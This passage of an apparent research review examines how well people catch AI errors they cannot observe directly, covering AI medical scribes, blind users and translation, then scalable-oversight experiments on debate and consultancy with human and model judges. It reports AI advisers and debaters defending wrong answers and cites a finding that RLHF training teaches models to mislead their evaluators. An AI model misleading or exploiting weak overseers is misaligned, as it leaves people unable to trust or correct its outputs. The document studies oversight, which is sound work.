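Clinicians' own error reports have the same limitation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report that 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. The physicians' most common concern was accidental omission, in 18% of the rated notes. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number could be higher.

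*For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This shows what careful review can achieve, but the result may not hold for busy clinicians working without the audio. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for someone who sees 20 patients. Clinicians adopt scribes largely to save time, so they have a reason to review more quickly.

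### Remembering the visit and reading the note later

A clinician who signs a note soon after the visit can check it against their own memory, which later readers cannot do. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means "plant care." That error was obvious to any reader. The cardiologists also caught a draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer. A cardiologist would know they had not given that advice, but if the line had stayed in, a family doctor reading the note a month later would have seen a sensible recommendation for a patient with cancer.

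Memory is a weaker check on details than on events. A clinician is likely to remember whether they examined a patient, but may not remember whether the patient said the pain began on Tuesday or Thursday, especially after seeing ten other people. Reading a fluent note could also lead the clinician to remember its details as what the patient said.

A clinician's memory sometimes contains the same error as the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 errors, ten misrepresenting the patient and ten misrepresenting the clinician. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, eight about the patient and three about the clinician. The other repeated 12, ten about the patient and two about the clinician. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language hears only the interpreter's version, so a note with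 the same mistake would match what they remember. A bilingual person could find the error by listening to a recording, if one existed.

Someone who has only the note can compare it with prescriptions, test results and earlier records. This may reveal a wrong dose, but it rarely helps to check what the patient said about their symptoms or habits, because the conversation may be the only source. If another clinician has copied a mistake into a later note, the two notes will agree because one was copied from the other.

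Patients also remember the visit, and they know things about themselves that the clinician doesn't. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient organization Healthwatch England found wrong medicines and diagnoses in notes from AI scribes. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later read in a medical letter that she had used psychedelic mushrooms. She knew this was false, but another doctor reading the letter would have had little reason to doubt it.

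## Laboratory experiments in which judges cannot see the evidence

Once the recording of a medical appointment is gone, nobody can count the errors in the note made from it. Researchers who study scalable oversight avoid this problem by running experiments in which they know the correct answer but hide the evidence from the judge, so they can measure how often the judge is right. In a typical experiment, the judge answers a question about a story they have never read. The judge gets help from AI models or people who have read it and may be arguing for the wrong answer.

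The stories usually come from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with hard questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time, and paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one. General knowledge is little help with an invented plot, and in 91% of cases judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

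### One round of debate

In the procedure that Michael and colleagues used, the judge gets a question about a story and two possible answers. The question might be why a pilot went back to his ship, and the answers might be that he had forgotten his tools and that he suspected sabotage. The judge first states how likely each answer seems. Two debaters who have read the story then each write an opening statement for a different answer, without seeing what the other is writing. Each debater has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. Yellow highlighting shows the judge which words are quoted from the story.

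The judge reads both statements, revises the probabilities and can put questions to either debater. The judge then either stops or asks for another round, in which the debaters can answer each other. Each extra round costs points:

judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction, a judge who is 80% sure scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, while a judge who gives each answer 50% scores −1. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting how sure they really are. Each debater's score depends on the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so both have an equal reason to persuade.

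The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge has a single adviser. In these experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

The quotations are the only part of either procedure that the judge can accept without trusting anyone. They show little of the story, an average of 3.5% in the debates between people, and the debaters choose what to quote. One might quote a sentence in which the pilot looks for his tools and leave out the next one, in which he finds a cut cable. In a debate, the opponent can quote the second sentence, but a judge with a single adviser has to think to ask for it.

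*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how much quotations matter, using a model as the judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue, so free argument helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story that fits the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to find out.

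### The founding experiments

An earlier experiment let people see the evidence but limited their time with it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Another group answered specialized exam questions. Without help, people got 49% of the story questions and 57% of the exam questions right. When they could chat with an error-prone AI assistant, their accuracy rose by up to 36 percentage points, and they beat the assistant working alone by about 10 points.

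Bowman and colleagues counted only four people's answers to 100 questions for each task. They excluded one person from each task, who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because the experiment required people who knew less than the model.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On the exam questions, but not the story questions, people who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting an error, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

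Michael and colleagues used human judges throughout and recruited most of their debaters and judges from New York University's debate team. They also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the debater or adviser. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and compared human judges with model judges.

| Experiment | Judges | Debaters or adviser | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with no help |
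|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate gave human judges a ten-point advantage over a single adviser in two of the three comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which defended wrong answers unconvincingly. Judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended (the detection rate), but also 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). They detected only 60% of human advisers' wrong answers.

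An opposing debater seems to help by revealing evidence that a single adviser would withhold. When Khan and colleagues' judges wrongly believed a single adviser, the cause in 74% of cases was that the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the key evidence. A judge who asks for contradicting evidence and gets none can't tell whether any exists. In debates, the most common cause of mistaken verdicts, present in 67% of them, was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which a more skillful debater could correct.

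Judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right than that of the blind people checking groceries, who felt almost as sure about wrong labels as about right ones. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Michael and colleagues' judges did less well at the top of the scale. They were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people.

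### Advisers selected or trained to persuade

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making an AI more persuasive. The AI wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a separate model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. The model judge's accuracy fell when a single adviser used this method, which helped wrong answers more than right ones. Accuracy rose when two debaters used it, since it then helped the right answers more.

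Nobody trained the advisers in that experiment, but standard training can similarly push a model to sound convincing whether or not it is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this process, because if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training will reward whatever sounds true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

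### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

Debate's advantage depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that consultancy is too easy to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who hears a single side, which is wrong half the time.

An adviser who can choose which answer to defend is more realistic but creates the opposite problem. Models usually choose correctly on questions they find easy, so a judge who believes everything would look excellent, like the overseer in the earlier table who accepts every output. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth:

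advantage of truth = log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the answer is true, and *p*₂ is the probability when it is false. If a judge gives true answers a probability of 0.8 and false ones 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. The advantage is zero for a judge who is certain of everything the AI claims. In a small test on 100 arithmetic word problems with a model as the judge, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than a baseline in which the judge heard no argument.

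### Confirmation bias in human judges

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with human judges and a more realistic adviser. The AI gave its own answer, which was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language that almost nobody speaks. Participants could see each question in full but rarely had the expertise to answer it, so they were more like patients than blind users.

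In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. GPT-3.5 had already answered three of them correctly and one incorrectly. Participants gave an initial answer, chatted with the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them also read a short argument for each answer, which the model had written, before the chat.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, below the model's 75%. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

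Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a detection rate of about 38%. Combined with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that participants did not choose the model's answer in about 18% of the cases where it was right. At these rates, about 20% of the model answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's original answers.

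Even 38% probably overstates how much people caught by questioning the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 12 others, people succeeded for an unrelated reason, such as selecting an answer they hadn't intended, or without learning anything useful. That leaves 40 cases, about 21% of the 192, in which people drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them. A more consistent model would give people fewer contradictions to find.

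The second experiment removed several obstacles. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read a detailed answer from GPT-4, made a new estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and made a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

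The lists didn't help. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. The lists made people slower to accept the AI's correct answers, but not its wrong ones.

One of the published questions suggests why. The task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Two of GPT-4's six suggestions were to look up those words, which could settle the matter. Another two were to check phrases that appeared in both options, so a person who followed them could confirm that much of the AI's explanation was true without learning anything about which option was right. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

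Participants' online research made them more confident even in the AI's wrong answers. The same happened in a later group of 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favor information that supports what they already believe. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies can seem to support the conclusion.

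The experiment doesn't prove that explanation. People moved toward the AI's answer more strongly when it was right, so their research was of some use, and the sources they found may sometimes have been misleading. A direct test would compare people who researched the same questions with and without seeing the AI's answer first. Ten people recruited to work without any AI got 73% right, the same as people who had both the AI's answer and its suggestions. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer helped or harmed.

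Another experiment suggests that hearing both sides can limit increases in false confidence but not prevent them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Both groups were more accurate with debate. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% with the single adviser and 9.9% with debate.

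Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by simply consulting a modern model that chooses its own answer. The earlier experiments found ten-point advantages only over advisers who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Model judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* made this more demanding comparison, but with models as judges. The judge saw the entire problem and a stronger model's proposed solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution before the judge decided. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree.

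The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge therefore has to do both to score well. If 90% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 47%.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy | Judge checked the solution itself: debate |
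|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Critics sometimes missed a wrong solution but seldom invented a fault in a correct one.

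In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less for themselves once they had a critic. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution, based on a review of their written reasoning. The gpt-oss judge usually summarized what the critic had written instead of testing it. Since both problems occurred in the same pairings and there were only five pairings in total, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

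The critic's first comment provided nearly all of the benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique takes much less work to produce than three rounds of argument, and an ordinary user would be more likely to read it. But these judges could test a criticism by running through the code or the puzzle, which a patient can't do with a criticism of a diagnosis.

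The stronger models were also not far ahead of their judges on the programming tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games played entirely between models to estimate how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 rating points stronger. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% in three other games, and they were lower against still stronger systems.

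### What patients and blind users lack

The laboratory judges knew that exactly one of two answers was correct, so if they recognized the wrong one, they also knew the right one. A blind person who rejects a label still doesn't know what is in the can. Michael and colleagues also told their judges the correct answer after every session so that they could learn from mistakes, which was possible only because the researchers already had the answers.

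The judges were also unusually well prepared. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. By contrast, the blind participants who checked groceries took four to seven seconds on average to reach a verdict, which is more realistic for everyday questions.

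Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than most users would expect from a good AI. Suppose the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found for judges with debate applies equally to right and wrong answers, so that judges catch 88% of wrong answers and reject 12% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 answers these judges will catch 88 of the 100 errors but also reject 108 of the 900 correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 10% to 1.5%, a large gain in safety. However, more than half of the rejections are mistaken, and someone who accepted every answer would be right more often, 90% of the time instead of 88%.

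Real judges would probably not keep those rates, because people who know that errors are rare have good reason to accept more answers. They would then raise fewer false alarms but also miss more errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who knew that the AI was usually right, caught far fewer errors than judges who expected to be misled half the time. The tasks and methods also differed, so the expected error rate explains only some of that gap.

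Everyday users also rarely have an AI assigned to argue against the answer they received. They can ask a second chatbot for objections, but many won't think to do so unless they already have doubts. Question tables and backtranslation give people who send translations something to compare, but neither comes from an opponent looking for the most damaging evidence.

Verified quotations would also be hard to reproduce in some settings. A patient's chatbot could quote a health service's website, and software could confirm that the words appear there, but not that they apply to the patient. A blind person's photograph of a label comes with no separate text to search, so the software would have to read the label itself and might make the same mistake as the AI it was checking. For someone using translation, software could verify every quotation from the original, but the person could not read them.

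## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A laboratory judge who hasn't read the story can still rely on a verified quotation from it. A blind person can feel whether a package holds liquid, and someone sending a translation can compare two English sentences. The table lists what evidence each group had, how well it did and which aid helped most.

| Setting | What the overseer lacks | Independent check that remains | What researchers measured | Main number | Best aid and its effect |
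|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind users, product labels (Hong and Kacorri) | Sight of the label | Touch, sound, any remaining sight | Wrong labels caught | 49% | "Don't know" messages prompted new photographs; effect on detection not measured |
| Blind users, long descriptions (Chen and colleagues) | Sight of the image | Background knowledge | Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | Comparing nine descriptions: 2.62 |
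| Reading a translation (Xiao and colleagues) | The original language | Context | Ratings of faulty translations | No significant drop among people without Spanish | None tested |
| Sending health advice (Ki and colleagues) | The recipient's language | A few familiar words, a bilingual reviewer | Right decisions about good and bad translations | 73% and 51% | Question-and-answer tables: 85% and 69% |
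| Sending discharge instructions (Mehandru and colleagues) | The patient's language | A qualified translator | Physicians withholding each of six risky translations | 23% to 80% with quality estimation | Backtranslation: 71% to 97% |
| Patients using chatbots (Bean and colleagues) | Medical training | Symptoms, health websites, a doctor | Final answers naming a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | None tested |
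| Deaf readers of captions (Koenecke and colleagues) | The sound | Lip movements, hearing companions | Segments with invented text | 1.4% | Marked words; effect on detection unknown |
| Clinicians editing AI drafts (Yesil) | Time, and in some products the recording | Memory, patient records | Errors corrected | 55% | None tested |
| Laboratory judges (Khan and colleagues) | The story | Verified quotations | Right verdicts | 78% with one adviser | Debate: 88% |

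### Which numbers can be compared

The 49%, the 55%, and the senders' 51% and 69% are all shares of errors that people caught, but the errors were very different. The physicians' figures are similar measures, although each covers a single translation. The figures for flagged claims per image are counts, the 1.4% describes the software rather than the people who read its output, and ratings of trust or quality record only attitudes.

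An overseer's accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. An overseer who catches half of all errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs judges 90.5% of outputs correctly if 10% of them are wrong, but only 72.5% if half are wrong. Accuracy also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. A laboratory judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time, whereas a patient who has to name a medical condition will almost never guess it.

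Where both the detection rate and the false alarm rate are available, sensitivity gives a fairer comparison.

| Overseers | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory judges with GPT-4 as sole adviser | 87% | 26% | 1.8 |
| Blind users checking groceries | 43% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Senders with question-and-answer tables | 69% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Senders with backtranslation | 62% | 20% | 1.2 |
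| Senders with no aid | 51% | 27% | 0.6 |
| People questioning GPT-3.5 about law, medicine or Lojban | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |
| People rating GPT-3's medical answers | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |

The blind users' detection rate here is the pooled 43%, not the 49% average of individual rates. These values depend on which errors people faced. GPT-4 produced weak arguments for wrong answers in 2023, and researchers had planted the errors in the Spanish translations. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between about 0.6 and about 1.5 is large. Every group above that gap had something to compare the output with, such as an object, a quotation or a second English text. The groups below it mostly had only the output and their own knowledge.

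### Accepting good outputs and missing bad ones

In six of the seven rows, people were more likely to accept a correct output than to reject a wrong one. The exception is the laboratory judges, who knew their adviser would defend the wrong answer about half the time. Senders who got written explanations were almost even, accepting 71% of correct outputs and rejecting 68% of wrong ones.

This pattern doesn't prove that good outputs are easier to recognize. Someone who accepts 90% of outputs at random will confirm 90% of the good ones and catch 10% of the bad ones, even if they can't tell the two apart. Much of the difference probably comes from a general readiness to accept outputs.

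Confidence made the imbalance worse for people sending translations. In Ki and colleagues' study, participants without an aid had a confidence-weighted accuracy of 0.402 on good translations but 0.024 on bad ones. A score near zero means confident mistakes almost cancelled out confident right answers. Question-and-answer tables raised the score for bad translations to 0.335, still below the unaided score for good ones.

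The Oxford trial is a partial counterexample, because participants often discarded good suggestions. But their conversations with the AI typically mentioned two or more conditions, so even participants who were ready to accept what it told them had to choose between conditions.

### Polish and detail as signs of accuracy

When people can't check whether an output is accurate, they tend to judge it by how well it is written. Clumsy English damaged readers' trust in a translation far more than a fluent mistranslation did, and laypeople considered GPT-3's inaccurate medical answers at least as valid as doctors' terse replies. This habit can also lead people to reject good outputs, as the physicians probably did when they saw awkward backtranslations.

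General skepticism about AI offers little protection. Before the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the blind participants rated the reliability of AI image descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated individual descriptions at 5.78 on average, although the researchers had chosen images that are difficult for models.

How often participants flagged claims also depended on why the image was difficult. With a single description, they flagged 14 claims in 15 viewings of poor-quality photographs but only five in 15 viewings of maps, graphs and other images that models interpret badly. When they could compare nine descriptions with a summary, the counts rose to 53 and 36. Models often describe blurred photographs in vague or tentative terms, which gives the listener a reason for doubt. A misreading of a clear graph may be worded as confidently as a correct reading. The two sets of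 images may also have produced different numbers of errors, so the wording probably explains only part of the difference.

### Detection depends on the remaining check

People did best on errors that they could detect with the checks still available to them. Blind participants could tell broth from diced tomatoes but not Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. Among museum visitors, only those who knew Spanish well noticed translations that were fluent but wrong.

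People don't always use the checks available to them, as the uncorrected abbreviations in discharge documents showed. Hong and Kacorri cite research in which people overlooked more than half of speech recognition errors when they had no visual cues. That is the closest available figure to a detection rate for transcripts, although it doesn't come from deaf people reading captions.

Some people do much better than average. Blind participants' detection rates varied widely, and 25 of the 73 people Ki and colleagues recruited made more than 70% of their decisions correctly. In the Oxford trial, at least one person steered the model away from a misunderstanding and reached the right conclusion. Better training or selection of overseers might therefore help, but the studies seldom show what the successful people did differently.

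A more effective checking aid can take less mental effort to use. Ki and colleagues' participants rated the mental burden of question-and-answer tables at 4.00 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for error highlights, the least effective aid. People also may not ask for the aid that would help them most. When Mehandru and colleagues asked physicians how they wanted to be informed about translation quality, the physicians' first choice was a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct. Backtranslation doesn't give a verdict, but physicians who had it were much better at stopping dangerous errors.

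### Delay, feedback and control of the input

People who can postpone a decision only need to suspect an error to avoid acting on it. A blind person can leave two similar cans unopened until a friend visits, and a physician can sometimes hold back written instructions until a translator has reviewed them. Someone reading live captions or deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance often has to act at once, as the museum visitors did, and so also needs to work out the right answer.

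People also differ in whether they learn that an output was wrong. Judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues heard the correct answer after every session, and museum visitors learned whether they had chosen the right picture. A blind person usually finds out what was in a can by opening it. But someone who sends a translated message may never hear that the translation was wrong, and a patient who recovers after bad advice may credit the advice. One of Hong and Kacorri's interviewees learned of some text recognition errors only because sighted people pointed them out. Without feedback, users can't estimate how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors they miss.

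People who control the AI's input can reduce its errors even when they can't recognize them. Blind users can photograph another side of an object, senders can simplify their English, and patients can describe more symptoms. These steps lower the AI's error rate, *e*, without requiring a higher detection rate, *d*. A person reading a finished translation or an old medical note can't change the input unless they can reach whoever wrote or said the original.

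However, people who control the input can also cause errors without realizing it, for example by not mentioning that a headache came on suddenly. An app can warn a user that a photograph is too dark, but nothing in a patient's message shows that an important symptom is missing.

### How better AI changes the reward for checking

Suppose that an overseer always catches half of the errors (*d* = 50%) and rejects 5% of the correct outputs (*f* = 5%), while the AI improves. The share of rejections that are justified is

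justified share = *ed* / [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

| AI's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Justified share of rejections | Outputs checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 45 | 53% | 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 49.5 | 9% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 2,000 |

At an error rate of 10%, slightly more than half of this person's suspicions are correct. At 1%, if they call a volunteer each time they suspect an error, the volunteer will tell them in about ten out of eleven calls that the AI was right. The person's judgment is as good as before, but they will learn from experience that their doubts are usually mistaken.

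Catching each error also takes more work as errors become rarer. Blind participants took roughly five seconds to judge a grocery label. At that speed, catching one error takes less than two minutes at an error rate of 10% and about 17 minutes at 1%.

A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output. Suppose an overseer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs does this, and now catches 25% and rejects 1%. Their ability to tell errors from correct outputs is about the same as before. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, they miss 25 more errors per 1,000 outputs and make 36 fewer needless rejections, or about 1.4 fewer for each extra error missed. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they miss 2.5 more errors and make about 40 fewer needless rejections, or about 16 fewer for each extra error missed.

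Relaxing is therefore reasonable at 1% unless a missed error does more harm than 16 needless rejections. A wrong shade of shirt usually doesn't, but a wrong dose clearly can, since a rejection may only mean taking another photograph. The danger is that people who get used to relaxing about shirts will do the same with medicine.

Better AI still makes users safer on average. Someone who accepts every output from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time accepts 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, while the careful overseer in the example misses 50 when the error rate is 10%. This comparison assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the ones that disappeared. Accepting everything also leaves the user dependent on the AI staying accurate. A user who stops checking because the AI handles clear photographs well has little protection when they take a blurred one.

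### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The calculation keeps the overseer's detection rate fixed, but people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

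*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this problem also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

Errors were frequent in the experiments on AI output, affecting from about a quarter of the grocery labels to about half of the translations. People using a more accurate product might detect a smaller share of its errors, even if the errors were equally easy to recognize, so detection rates in everyday use might be lower than in these experiments. The size of this effect is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures, rather than checking a label by touch or comparing two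 texts.

Researchers offer different explanations for why people miss rare targets more often. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze the effect as a shift in criterion, meaning that people require more evidence before they report a rare target. This is the same adjustment as the move from 50% and 5% to 25% and 1%, so it also reduces false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. An overseer whose attention wanders misses more errors without necessarily rejecting fewer good outputs.

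*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that, as expected, people who label data for AI systems missed targets more often and raised false alarms less often as targets became rarer. In one of its experiments, when targets appeared 10% of the time, individuals missed more than half of them.

Asking more people reduced errors in most other conditions but didn't solve that problem, because a majority vote among people who share a tendency to accept can be worse than one person's judgment. If five people each independently miss 30% of targets, a majority will miss only 16%, but if each misses 55%, a majority will miss 59%.

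Other remedies have also had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one improved detection of rare targets. They added short periods in which targets were common and told people whether their answers were right, which also caused more false alarms. An AI product could copy this method by occasionally planting errors and then revealing them, but a blind person who needs to read a medicine label may not welcome a false answer, even briefly. False feedback, a remedy named in the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, would be even harder to justify in a product that people need to trust.

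### Evidence from other combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They were worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If people could reliably tell an AI's good outputs from its bad ones, the two together should usually do better than either alone.

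Combining people with AI improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. A person who is better at a task can presumably recognize more of the AI's mistakes. Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with tasks where the AI is better.

That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated it for generative AI, using software agents to find new studies and extract their results. By October 26, 2026, the update included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

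| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone. AI therefore helps people considerably, but the results would often be better if the stronger of the two, the person or the AI, did the task alone.

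Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI working alone did better than doctors using it. In one, AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and in the other it only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In Bean and colleagues' own trial, models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of participants using the same model got the matching scenario right.

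These results fit the pattern in the table, but they don't measure error detection directly. A person and an AI working together can fall short because the person accepts wrong outputs, rejects right ones or gives the AI poor information. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of the result for any particular task. The software agents may have made mistakes when collecting the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

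Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, whether they were compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers caution that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests giving people the parts they can judge, such as deciding whether a message is important enough to need a human translator.

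People also gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI explained its output. This is consistent with the translation results, where explanations helped but backtranslation and question-and-answer tables helped more.

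## What the cases imply for scalable oversight proposals

The everyday cases bear on scalable oversight through a simple argument:

1. People who can't observe the facts miss many of an AI's ordinary errors.
2. People who oversee AI that knows more than they do can't observe the relevant facts either.
3. Those overseers will therefore miss many errors too, unless they get something better than today's users have.

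Blind participants missed about half of the wrong grocery labels, and people sending translations missed about half of the bad ones before they had an aid. These averages combine errors that people nearly always caught with errors they had almost no chance of catching, such as a label that confused two colas. More precisely, people miss most of the errors that the checks still available to them can't reveal, so how many they miss overall depends on which kinds of errors the AI makes.

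It is less certain that overseers of advanced AI will be in the same position. Someone who supervises an AI that writes code can read and run all of its code, whereas a blind user can't see any of the label. The supervisor lacks expertise, which specialists and extra time can partly supply.

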